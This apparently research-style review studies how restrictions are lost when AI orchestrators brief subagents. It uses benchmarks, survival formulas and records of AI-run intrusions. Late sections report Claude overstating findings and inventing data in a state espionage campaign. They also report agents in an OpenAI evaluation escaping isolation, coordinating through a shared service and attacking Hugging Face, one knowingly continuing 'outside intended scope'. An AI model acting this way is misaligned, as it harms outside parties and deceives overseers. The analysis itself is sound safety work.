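A difference between models doesn't explain the gap between these two experiments, because Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that copied well in Zeng's experiment. In 68 episodes with its reasoning mode off, it weakened 60% of the restrictions and took a forbidden action half the time. With reasoning on, the figures were 56% and 37%.

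Zeng's explanation is that the relay agents only had to reproduce a message, while agents in other studies had to turn it into something else. This fits the results of Sun and colleagues, in which handoffs that carried the restriction forward in full lost nothing, and losses began when the model had to write a summary or fit the restriction into a plan.

The experiments also differ in other ways. Zeng measured whether a fact was still in the message, while Sun and colleagues measured whether it still had force. If a brief calls a missing approval a formality, a reader can still correctly answer "Is the approval missing?", so Zeng's method would record no loss. Only Sun and colleagues put pressure on the restriction. Neither study isolated the effect of rewriting instead of copying, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

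Zeng contrasts the near-perfect copying with a result from another paper, *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), in which accuracy reportedly fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. Zeng describes that paper as a study of pipelines with many stages, but its October 2026 version studies specialists who report directly to a coordinator. The second-hand figure probably comes from an earlier version with a different setup, and it is a weak basis for estimating how fast a restriction would disappear.

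Orchestrators nearly always have to rewrite the task specification, because they divide the work. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare count of what gets lost when nobody is trying to cause the loss. In the benchmark, a model has to build an AI agent for a business task such as reviewing contracts. An orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and then delegates the programming to a subagent, which sees only the orchestrator's written instructions and any files already in the workspace.

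The orchestrator's instructions specify the format of incoming documents, whose contents are in a field called "file_data". A program that looks for any other name can't read the document. In one build, the orchestrator's prompt to the subagent described the text only as "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed three other field names, so the finished agent produced contract reviews without access to the contracts' text.

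Srivastava and colleagues searched 292 builds for this kind of failure. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator had the field name, but no brief contained it and the finished program never used it. Only 126 builds involved attached documents, so the more meaningful rate is 29 in 126, or 23%. This rate is per build, since an orchestrator may brief the subagent several times in one build.

The true rate of loss is probably higher. The researchers counted it as a programming error if an orchestrator passed the name on only after the subagent had written the code. They also started from failed programs, so they missed cases where the brief omitted the name but the subagent found or guessed it anyway.

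| Orchestrator | Builds that lost the field name (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

The two best results are encouraging, though zero in 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Results also differed between tasks. The orchestrators lost the field name in 24 of 42 builds for contract review and in 1 of 42 for customer calls. The customer-call task repeated the name in its own description, while the contract task relied on the general instructions to give it. By analogy, an orchestrator may be more likely to pass on a restriction if the firm states it next to the task it affects, rather than only in a list of rules at the start.

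Losing a required field name has visible effects. Builds for contract review that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others, though some of that gap must be because weaker models lost the name more often. Losing a prohibition might not have lowered the score at all. The researchers suspect that their orchestrators also failed to pass on business rules and the customer's answers, but they could not reliably count those losses.

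Stojanovska and colleagues also checked how often their orchestrators added details that the user had not supplied when rewriting a task. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about books, its instructions to the subagent often specified what kind of work a title was. This description was correct 93% of the time for books published before its training data ended, and 6% of the time for newer ones. When GPT-5 searched the web itself, it was correct 63% of the time for the newer books. When its guess was wrong, its context contained both the guess and the search results that contradicted it.

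A subagent's brief doesn't show which parts are guesses. Given a question about *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, GPT-5 instructed its subagent to find a film with that title. The right book appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent ignored it and guessed 1913, which GPT-5 gave as its final answer. An orchestrator could mislead a subagent about permission in the same way, for instance by assuming that every machine connected to the staff portal was part of the test.

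### Going back to the original

The October 2026 version of the work by Ao and colleagues is useful here for its theory. They separate two reasons why an agent may make the wrong decision. Let $H$ be everything the agent has received. The chance of failure is

$$V(H) + e(H)$$

where $V(H)$ is the lowest failure rate that anyone could achieve with that information, and $e(H)$ is the extra failure that comes from using it badly. Reviewing the same messages again can reduce $e(H)$. To reduce $V(H)$, the agent has to obtain something new from the source.

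Suppose a brief doesn't mention the payroll server, and the server is off limits in 30% of the cases that would produce such a brief. A subagent that has to decide from the brief alone whether it may touch the server will be wrong at least 30% of the time, however long it reasons. If it always stays away, it will be wrong in the other 70% of cases, because Ao and colleagues also count an unnecessary refusal as a failure. The subagent can avoid these errors by asking one question of someone who has the specification.

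They also show that equally long and accurate messages can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose a coordinator must determine whether two providers are free in the same one of 100 time slots. Each provider is free in only one slot, and two specialists may each report one digit of the slot number. If both report the tens digit, the coordinator may need ten more checks. If one reports the tens digit and the other the units, it needs at most two. Their model assumes that every message is true, so it doesn't cover a brief that misstates a restriction, but it shows why a short, correct brief can still leave out what the next decision depends on.

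Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much an agent gains from going back to the source. Agents played 56 small text-based puzzles with hidden rules. In each "life", an agent tries actions, sees the results, and can earn up to five marks. It usually needs several lives to work out the rules. Every puzzle's rules fit in a 300-character note, and an agent that receives this note nearly always succeeds.

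Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives:

- In "memory", one agent plays all eight and remembers everything.
- In "relay", eight agents play one life each and pass on a note of 300 characters, written from the previous note and the latest life.
- In "compaction relay", the notes are just as short, but their writers can read the full record of every earlier life.
- In "record relay", each new agent receives the full record and no note.

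If $M$, $R$, $C$ and $F$ are the average marks for these four in the order listed, the total loss splits into three parts:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

$M - F$ is the cost of changing the agent, $F - C$ the cost of squeezing the record into a short note, and $C - R$ the cost of writing notes from notes. Liu measured all three on the ten puzzles where each model's total loss was largest:

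| Model | Changing the agent | Squeezing the record into a note | Writing notes from notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent caused no loss for the two stronger models. Most of their loss came from writing new notes from earlier notes, and access to the record recovered 82% of it for Astra and 70% for Sol. Terra recovered only 40%, perhaps because it was worse at summarising a long record.

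These percentages may be too high. Liu chose the puzzles on which the relay had done worst compared with memory, and some of those relays had probably been unlucky, so almost any new attempt at them would have looked better. The result for Sol on all 56 puzzles is a fairer test. Access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.15 to 0.64 marks. The effect is therefore real, though we can't be very sure of its size.

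The chain preserved conclusions well but was bad at reaching them. A rule stated correctly in Sol's note stayed in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing rule was added only 14% of the time. Liu's explanation is that an agent can't tell which observations will matter until it understands the rule, so it leaves them out, and the next agent can't combine them with its own.

Most of this loss would not apply to a plainly stated prohibition, because agents don't need to work it out. The rule about suppliers' property is more vulnerable because applying it can require combining observations from different subagents. One subagent might see an unfamiliar company's name on a machine, and another might see the same name on an invoice. Each observation looks trivial alone and could drop out of a summary before anyone realised that together they showed the machine was off limits.

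Liu's puzzles include rules that are a little like prohibitions, since some actions end a life at once. The notes didn't omit these more often than other rules. But the agents had a strong reason to remember them, because breaking one lost them marks, whereas a subagent in the security test would face no penalty for touching the payroll server.

Better instructions for the writer didn't make up for a lack of access to the record. On its ten hardest-hit puzzles, Sol scored 1.65 marks with the ordinary request for a note, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the previous note, and 1.57 with a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. With access to the record, it scored 3.47. It did about as well with a 1,500-character note, scoring 3.83, so a longer brief may be a fair second choice where nobody has kept the record.

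Stojanovska and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they told subagents to report any web page they couldn't open. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the 0.89 it achieved alone. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64 with the same instruction. Zeng's instruction to keep every fact worked with a strong model, but that agent had the complete message and only had to reproduce it.

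Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the interface specification as a file, so the field name no longer depends on the orchestrator's summary. They haven't tested this in their own system. In the commercial programming tools they used for comparison, one agent both reads the specification file and writes the code, and it read the attachments in all 54 relevant builds. A firm could also put its restrictions in such a file, like the rules file in Claude Code, but a confidently worded brief might still lead a subagent to ignore them.

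## How losses add up along a chain and across a tree of agents

None of these experiments followed a restriction down through several layers of delegation, so we have to calculate its chances there from what happens at a single handoff. The simplest calculation assumes that every handoff keeps the restriction with the same probability $q$, whatever happened at the other handoffs, and that no agent restores it once it has gone. It then survives $n$ handoffs with probability

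$$S_n = q^n$$

At $q = 0.99$ it survives six handoffs 94% of the time, and at $q = 0.90$ only 53% of the time. (MAST's label shares can't supply $q$, because they count failure labels and not handoffs.)

A tree has many more handoffs than layers. If an orchestrator briefs five subagents and each of those briefs five more, there are 30 handoffs, 5 in the first layer and 25 in the second. Every agent has the restriction only if all 30 handoffs preserve it, so the chance that at least one agent lacks it is $1 - q^{30}$, which is 26% at $q = 0.99$ and 96% at $q = 0.90$.

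But each agent in the bottom layer is only two handoffs from the orchestrator, so each has the restriction 98% of the time at $q = 0.99$ and 81% of the time at $q = 0.90$. If only one bottom-layer subagent, the one examining the staff portal, can reach the payroll server, the firm should worry about the 2% chance that this agent lacks the restriction at $q = 0.99$. If any of the 30 agents might find a way there, the 26% chance that at least one lacks it is more relevant. Neither figure is the chance of a trespass, because an agent that lacks the restriction may never try to access the server.

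Losses near the top do more damage, since a first-layer subagent that never received the restriction can't pass it on to its own five subagents. Including those subagents, an average of 0.55 agents lack the restriction at $q = 0.99$ and 5.25 at $q = 0.90$. Having more rules also raises the risk of a loss. The firm in the example has three, and if each independently has a 99% chance of surviving each handoff, some agent will lack at least one rule in 60% of runs. To keep the chance that any agent lacks a given rule below 5%, the agents could lose that rule at no more than about one handoff in 585.

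Nobody has a good estimate of $q$ for restrictions. Even for the two best orchestrators in AppSci-Bench, the true rate of losing the field name could range from zero to about 15% of builds. If that were a rate per handoff, the chance of a gap somewhere in this tree could range from zero to over 99%.

### Checking the formula against real chains

In Zeng's copying experiment, the strong model's recall in its worst format, a list of key–value lines, was about 0.973 after the first handoff and still about 0.973 after six. The formula predicts the same rate of loss at every handoff, which would have left $0.973^6$, or 0.85. The model lost a little when it first converted the brief into that format and then copied the result almost perfectly.

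The weak model lost facts at every hop, so it provides a better test:

| Format | Recall after hop 1 | Recall after hop 6 | Formula's prediction for hop 6 | Average kept per later hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text with an instruction to keep every fact | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 97% |
| JSON | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 99% |
| Subject–predicate–object lines | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 94% |
| Key–value lines | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 96% |

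The formula fits plain text well but fits everything else badly. A version with two rates, $S_n = a\,b^{\,n-1}$, where $a$ applies to the first handoff and $b$ to each later one, would fit much better.

A tree of orchestrators may not get the benefit of a high $b$. Zeng's agents only copied, but an orchestrator in the middle of a tree has to write new briefs, so each of its handoffs may be more like a first conversion than a later copy. The simple formula, with $q$ set to the first-hop rate, may therefore overstate the losses from copying but be about right for repeated delegation, which Zeng didn't test.

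Zeng cites a fall from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, which comes from the March 2026 version of the paper by Ao and colleagues. The 90.7% is the accuracy of a single GPT-4.1-mini agent that reads a multiple-choice question and answers it with no handoff. Because it is not a rate per stage, the formula does not predict $0.907^5$, or 61%, after five stages, and the gap between 61% and 22.5% does not show that losses compound much faster than the formula allows.

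Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents. It was 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, the last slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. About a quarter of the single agent's lead over guessing (16 of 66 points) remained after the first handoff, and adding a third agent caused no further loss. If only a quarter of the lead had remained after each handoff, three agents would have scored about 29%.

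The prompts suggest why accuracy fell so much at the first handoff. In the three-agent version, the first agent had to describe what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering. Its instructions didn't require it to pass on the four options, although the last agent had to choose one of them by letter and never saw the question. When the agents instead passed along a probability for each of the four options, accuracy over three stages was 75.2%, compared with 58.1% for prose on the same 50 questions. The collapse therefore reflects a brief poorly suited to the agent that received it, so it can't be used to estimate loss per layer.

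### Repair

The formula's other assumptions are also doubtful, and relaxing them changes the answer by different amounts. Suppose first that an agent can restore a missing restriction. If each handoff loses it with probability $\ell$ and regains it with probability $r$, then

$$S_n = \frac{r}{r+\ell} + \frac{\ell}{r+\ell}\,(1-\ell-r)^n$$

With a loss of 0.1 and a recovery of 0.3 per hop, survival after five hops is 77%, compared with 59% without repair. Repair matters more in longer chains, because survival levels off at 75% with repair but falls to 12% after 20 hops without it.

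The 0.3 is invented, and real recovery may be lower. In Liu's puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes kept a rule 89% of the time and gained a missing one 14% of the time. At those rates, survival would level off at 56%. That overstates how well a prohibition would survive, because each of Liu's agents could work out the rule from fresh observations. Zeng's agents had only the message, and they carried a planted wrong name to the end in nearly every chain. A subagent with no hint that the payroll server is off limits is in much the same position.

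Repairing a lost restriction later in the chain also does not undo what an agent has already done without it. The 77% is the chance that the fifth agent has the restriction. The chance that all five had it is still 59%, because a single loss leaves at least one agent without it. The 77% figure is the right one if the agents in the middle only pass messages on, and the 59% figure is right if each of them also operates on machines.

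### Unequal briefs and unequal handoffs

Some restrictions are easier to pass on than others. Suppose half the briefs contain a restriction that no agent ever drops ($q = 1$) and half contain one that agents keep 80% of the time. The average is still 90% per handoff, but 66% survive five handoffs, instead of the 59% that would survive if every restriction had a 90% chance at each handoff. The fragile restrictions tend to disappear early, leaving mostly durable ones. If agents always drop the same tenth of restrictions and never drop the others, 90% survive however long the chain is.

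So loss may be low at later handoffs because the restrictions that get that far are hard to lose, and not because the agents there are careful. Differences this large do occur. The AppSci-Bench orchestrators lost the same field name in more than half of the builds for one task and almost never for another.

Variation between the handoffs within one chain has the opposite effect and slightly lowers survival. If handoffs alternate between 100% and 80%, 64% survive four of them, against 66% at a steady 90%. More importantly, one very bad handoff can account for nearly all the loss. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, passing the restriction on in full did no damage, while multihop compression weakened it almost every time. A chain with one such compression and five faithful copies would therefore do about as badly as the compression alone. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) changes a single interface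 between two stages while keeping the stages, the number of model calls and the budget the same, and reports losses of up to 40 accuracy points. A developer with a long chain might do better to find the one bad handoff than to remove a layer.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

Independence is hard to believe when the same model writes all the briefs. If it considers the payroll rule irrelevant to one subagent, it will probably consider it irrelevant to the next. Take the tree of 30 handoffs at $q = 0.90$ again:

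| How losses occur | At least one agent lacks the restriction | All 30 lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 96% | 0.001% |
| Half from a common cause, half independently | 81% | 5% |
| All from a common cause | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, every brief loses the restriction in 5% of runs, and in the remaining runs each handoff loses it about 5.3% of the time. The chance of loss at a first-layer handoff is the same in every row, but correlation makes it much more likely that all the briefs lose the restriction and less likely that only isolated ones do.

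Whether that is better depends on what the firm can do about it. Someone who compares the briefs has a fair chance of noticing if one subagent out of 30 lacks the restriction, but if all 30 lack it, the briefs match and nothing looks wrong. A reviewer may not catch the omission either. If an orchestrator omits the restriction 10% of the time and a reviewer misses 10% of omissions, the omission should get through only 1% of the time, but if both run on the same model and overlook the same things, that rate could be as high as 10%.

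Messages can also create correlation between agents that started out independent. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that an agent may conform to a mistaken peer or keep an unsupported premise in later rounds.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) compares the two kinds of loss. Its main test used six multi-agent workflows and questions that require several facts. The researchers planted a factual error either in the task input shared by all agents or in one agent's input. The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, and the local one by about 2 to 4. With one language model, the shared error cut accuracy from 0.38 to 0.08 in a mesh where all agents exchange messages, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in a workflow with feedback. Although the planted errors were false facts rather than missing restrictions, an orchestrator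 that loses the payroll rule from its own context before writing any briefs introduces the same kind of shared error, which the independent model leaves out.

### What a message can't give back

There is a general reason why an agent that sees only the previous message can't recover what that message lacks. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive it for language-model agents. Let $Y$ be the truth that a decision depends on, such as whether the payroll server is off limits. Let $C$ be everything in the orchestrator's context and $M$ the brief it writes from $C$. The brief can depend on $Y$ only through $C$, so the three form a chain, $Y \leftrightarrow C \leftrightarrow M$, and the data-processing inequality applies:

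$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, a brief can contain no more information about the server than the orchestrator's context did.

Whatever rule a subagent uses to decide from the brief $M$, an agent with the full context $C$ could write the same brief, apply the same rule and be right equally often. The lowest achievable error rate with $C$ is therefore no higher than with $M$. The same reasoning applies to the next brief, which is written from $M$, and to each later brief in the chain.

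Ao and colleagues show that the losses along a chain also add up exactly, if we score each agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Write $M_0$ for the original and $M_k$ for the message after $k$ handoffs. The total loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(Y; M_{k-1} \mid M_k)$$

and each term is what one message contained about $Y$ that the next one no longer does. Suppose the server is as likely to be off limits as not, so that its status is worth one bit, and every brief either states the status or doesn't mention the server. If each handoff keeps the statement 90% of the time, the first loses 0.1 bits on average, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. That leaves 0.729 bits, which is $0.9^3$, so the survival formula is a special case of this sum. A handoff that loses nothing adds nothing to the sum, so length alone does no harm.

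The inequality applies to the best possible use of a text, and real models fall short of that. Tran and Kiela allow for this by replacing $C$ with a degraded version, for example one in which distracting material makes the relevant part hard to find. The full context is then not guaranteed to be better than the brief. A subagent with a ten-line brief that includes the payroll rule may well be safer than a single agent that has the same rule somewhere in 200,000 tokens.

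In their experiments, every system had the same budget of reasoning tokens to answer questions that need several steps. The single agent was the best system, or statistically level with it, at every budget except the smallest. Averaged over the models and datasets, the single agent scored 0.290 with 100 tokens, and a chain of agents scored 0.364. With 500 tokens, the single agent scored 0.390 and the chain scored 0.376.

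The inequality also applies only when the brief is the subagent's sole source. A second source removes the limit if it contains what is missing. When Ao and colleagues gave a single agent access to Wikipedia for the multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 87.2%, no better than without access. On questions about fictional entities, which the model had no information on, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. For the payroll rule, the useful source is the firm's specification, not a web search.

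### Giving later agents the original

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, measured how much it helps to show later agents the original problem. They built a chain of four agents for hard arithmetic word problems. The first extracts the quantities, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes the answer and the last formats it. Each later agent normally sees only the previous agent's message. In every faulty run, the researchers added a bogus step and a wrong answer to the first agent's message. They then showed the original problem to one, two or all three of the later agents.

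The results for Qwen3-14B, on 120 problems, were:

| Later agents that see the problem | Correct without the fault | Correct with the fault | Share of accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 21% | 0.37 |
| First one | 70% | 53% | 0.76 |
| First two | 87% | 60% | 0.69 |
| All three | 87% | 60% | 0.69 |

The agent directly after the fault did most of the repair, which took about 60 extra tokens per problem. Two other models improved similarly. The fault did no detectable harm on the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, but that model solved only 20% of the problems in the strict chain even without it.

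The problem's content made the difference, not the longer prompt. When Bu and colleagues replaced all the problem's words with blanks, retention fell to 0.22. They also tried an inspector, an extra agent that checks messages. Inspectors given the problem scored 36 to 61 points higher than inspectors without it, depending on the model. On both Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no answers. Passing along the full history of earlier messages was no substitute for the problem, because the history included the fault.

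This is close to what the data-processing inequality would lead us to expect. But even when every later agent could see the original problem, two of the four models scored higher (Phi-4 by 21 points and Llama by 12.5) when the researchers replaced the faulty message with a line containing no information. The faulty message therefore harmed these models' results even though they had the means to correct it. This supports the worry that a subagent might follow a confident brief that ignores the firm's restrictions, even with those restrictions in a file.

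The models were small and had their reasoning modes off, and the prompts told the later agents that they did not have the original even when they did. Stronger models would probably rely on the original more. A prohibition should also be easier to restore than a calculation, since the agent only has to read it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites a study closer to the case of restrictions, called MasDrift. In that study, tying each model call back to the original request reduced unauthorised actions.

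Direct access to the firm's own text stops losses from compounding down the layers, but the chance that some agent misses a rule still grows with the number of agents. Suppose all 30 agents in the tree receive that text, and each independently overlooks the payroll rule 1% of the time. The average number of agents without a working rule falls from 0.55 to 0.3, but the chance that at least one agent lacks it is still 26%. To reduce that chance, the firm needs either a much lower error rate per agent or a barrier that doesn't depend on the agents reading anything.

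### Does the arrangement matter?

Some arrangements of agents might contain errors better than others. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six systems and compared the scores on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it would make hard-to-spot mistakes or altered its messages directly, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones (where agents talk back and forth) and 23.7% in linear ones.

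The researchers' explanation for this apparent advantage of trees doesn't carry over to delegation. In their hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent sees several versions of the answer from agents that did the same subtask, so it can discard a bad one. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a different part of the task gets only one version of each result. The faulty agent was also always a worker, such as a programmer or a debater, and never the agent at the top. The experiment therefore measures how well a hierarchy absorbs bad results passed up from workers, and doesn't test what happens when the instructions passed down are missing a restriction.

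The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only two systems for each arrangement, and one linear system and one flat system did only the programming task, so the linear results on the other three tasks come from MetaGPT alone. In some systems the planted errors raised the score, by up to 12.1%. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old.

Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies, an inspector that reviews and corrects messages and an instruction that lets every agent challenge what it receives. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems. Bu and colleagues say the inspector had access to the original task, which fits their own finding that an inspector without that access is nearly useless.

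*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a newer study, ranks the arrangements differently. It introduces communication faults, including messages that never arrive, into 100 tasks with three arrangements and three models. Across 1,408 cases with faults, switching to the flat arrangement made 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs succeed, while switching the model did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%. In one of the five subject areas, flat teams still succeeded at least 94.4% of the time when a message was not delivered.

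The two studies may disagree because they planted different faults. An agent that compares several answers can help catch a wrong one, while agents that can ask each other questions directly can help when a message hasn't arrived. A dropped restriction is more like the undelivered message, except that no agent is expecting it, so none is likely to ask for it.

Differences in results between arrangements may also come from differences in what each agent can see. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* held the model, tools and prompt template fixed, varied only the coordination, and found no significant difference between any two of its five arrangements after correcting for multiple comparisons. It used 100 forecasting questions, too few to rule out moderate effects, and measured accuracy, not the spread of errors. But Bu and colleagues kept the arrangement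 fixed, changed only which agents could see the original problem, and nearly tripled the accuracy of a faulty chain.

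## Handoffs in intrusions carried out by AI agents

Most of the experiments on lost information used puzzles, office tasks or arithmetic, and the firm's security test is an invented example. But AI agents have carried out real intrusions, some authorised and some not, and researchers and AI companies have published records of several. These records cover delegation in some detail but restrictions much less. In the best documented case, some agents knew the limit and exceeded it.

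### Security tests that lost their findings

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *PentestGPT* (2023) describes an early tool that uses language models for this work. Its designers first tried the ordinary chat models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), the models suggested sensible ways to proceed, but they lost context as the conversation went on and became worse at choosing the next task.

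The designers responded by dividing the job among three modules, each with its own session. The first, in effect an orchestrator, keeps a tree of what the system has tried and found and what remains to be done. The second turns the next task into commands, and the third shortens the output before it goes back to the first. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compares the arrangement to a human team in which each tester reports results "without an exhaustive understanding of the broader context".

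The subagents therefore know little beyond their own task, and would learn of a restriction on another part of the network only from the brief.

PentestGPT beat the plain models on 13 practice machines with 182 subtasks. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) notes that in long sessions it still lost context, gave too much weight to recent material and invented commands. The machines came from HackTheBox and VulnHub, which supply them for people to attack, so there was little to prohibit and the tests could hardly show whether a prohibition would survive a handoff.

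*VulnBot* (2025) classified the causes of failure in 220 experiments with open models. Loss of session context was the main cause, both when the models were surveying a target and when they were attacking it. The models often forgot machines they had already scanned. *VulnBot* attributes this to the limited context window and very long outputs, so much of the loss happened within a session rather than in a handoff brief.

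These models lost findings, which an agent can recover by scanning again. The same cut in the context could also remove a prohibition, which scanning would not recover.

Later systems try to fix the problem, which suggests that it persisted. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports that many such systems lose or overwrite earlier context and fail to pass it between stages. It also points out that penetration tests depend on exact identifiers. Errors in these can affect a test's scope as well as its success. One wrong character in a machine's address could send a subagent to a machine the firm doesn't own, even if the brief kept every prohibition intact.

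*Big Enough to Break Out* describes a memory organised like a wiki. The model reads each source once, writes linked pages about it, and then answers from those pages without rereading the source. An older version of the study's memory used an adaptation of this pattern. The pattern should help findings accumulate, but if the model left a restriction out of the pages, later answers would lack it too, much as in Liu's chains of notes written from notes.

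### Planners and specialists

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues built a clearer example of delegation in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), where a planning agent explores the target and decides which subagents to call. On 14 real-world vulnerabilities that the agents had no prior description of, the team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent frameworks. The researchers say this is because a single agent struggles to plan over a long task while exploring many possibilities.

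This is decent evidence that delegation helps with intrusions, and that people who run them will therefore use it. But the score measures only success at exploiting vulnerabilities, so it would not show whether a prohibition was lost at a handoff.

*Incalmo* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plans and hands tasks to agents that are mostly ordinary programs. The researchers also tested replacing these programs with a language model. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the planner and every task agent, the system succeeded in none of three test environments. When they replaced only one program at a time, it could succeed in all three, depending on which program they replaced.

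This result could come from loss building up over many handoffs, but weak subagents would also produce it. The researchers tested four kinds of task agent and limited each to ten interactions per task. If each did its job 60% of the time, all four would succeed together only 13% of the time, even with perfect briefs.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports the trial closest to the firm's situation. The trial compared human professionals with AI agents on a live university network, where a mistake about scope could have done real damage. The agents included ARTEMIS, a new system that delegates work to subagents.

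The university's IT staff knew about the test. When their defences flagged an action they would normally have stopped, the staff approved it by hand to let the test continue. This meant that a person saw the most conspicuous actions, so the test can't show what the agents' briefs alone would have prevented.

Participants had up to ten hours of active work over four days, while most penetration tests take one or two weeks. A longer test would need more handoffs and summaries, giving the agents more chances to lose a restriction. The researchers left comparisons between different arrangements of agents to future work, and their samples were too small for statistical tests to have much power. The trial shows that AI agents can do this kind of work on a real network, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

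### An espionage campaign with human approval points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

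People chose which organisations to attack. An orchestrator then divided each attack into small technical tasks for Claude subagents, tracked progress, and combined the results. Anthropic's account isn't entirely clear about what the orchestrator was. In one passage, Claude itself divides up the attack, while in another it carries out individual actions inside a larger program whose "orchestration logic" decides what comes next.

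A program that fills in a template will omit the same information from every brief, so reading a few examples can reveal the loss. The loss is harder to find this way when a model writes each brief afresh, because the model may omit different information each time.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People mainly decided whether to move from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into the network, and which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude collected data for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review.

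Between these approvals, the agents largely chose their own route through the network, based on what they found there. The operators chose the target organisation but not the individual machines, although people also authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, too many for anyone to read every brief before it went out.

The approvals also depended on what the agents reported. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic gives no error rate, so we can't tell how much the checking slowed them down.

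These errors weaken human approval as a protection against specification loss, though they aren't specification loss themselves. If the agents wrongly told the firm that a supplier's unlisted machine was one of the firm's own web servers, the person in charge might approve a test of it.

The operators gave Claude subtasks without revealing their real purpose, so a brief can lack context because someone deliberately left it out. An annotator who saw only the briefs might mark this as information withholding, but the operators would not have considered it a failure, and a better orchestrator would not have fixed it. A brief that lacks context is therefore poor evidence that a handoff in an intrusion lost information by accident.

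Claude also kept structured files on what it had found and how far each attack had progressed. Anthropic says these files allowed a "seamless handoff between operators" and let operators resume work after interruptions. It lists the files' contents as findings, stolen credentials and data, methods and progress, and doesn't mention limits on what the agents could do. There is also evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

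Anthropic's account doesn't show an agent going somewhere the operators didn't want it to go. The campaign had no authorised scope, since none of the victims had agreed to it. The account shows that intruders delegate to AI agents on a large scale, but it can't show how well prohibitions are preserved when they do.

### Agents that knew the limit

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet.

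Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of those agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

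OpenAI gave each of these agents its own task, so none began as a subagent. The task was to exploit a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions made clear that the agent should use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used another approach. Many of the tasks were impossible (the test's designers estimated 30% to 40%), which OpenAI had not intended.

At least some of the agents understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another described the attack as "outside intended scope" but concluded "We should continue" after observing that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

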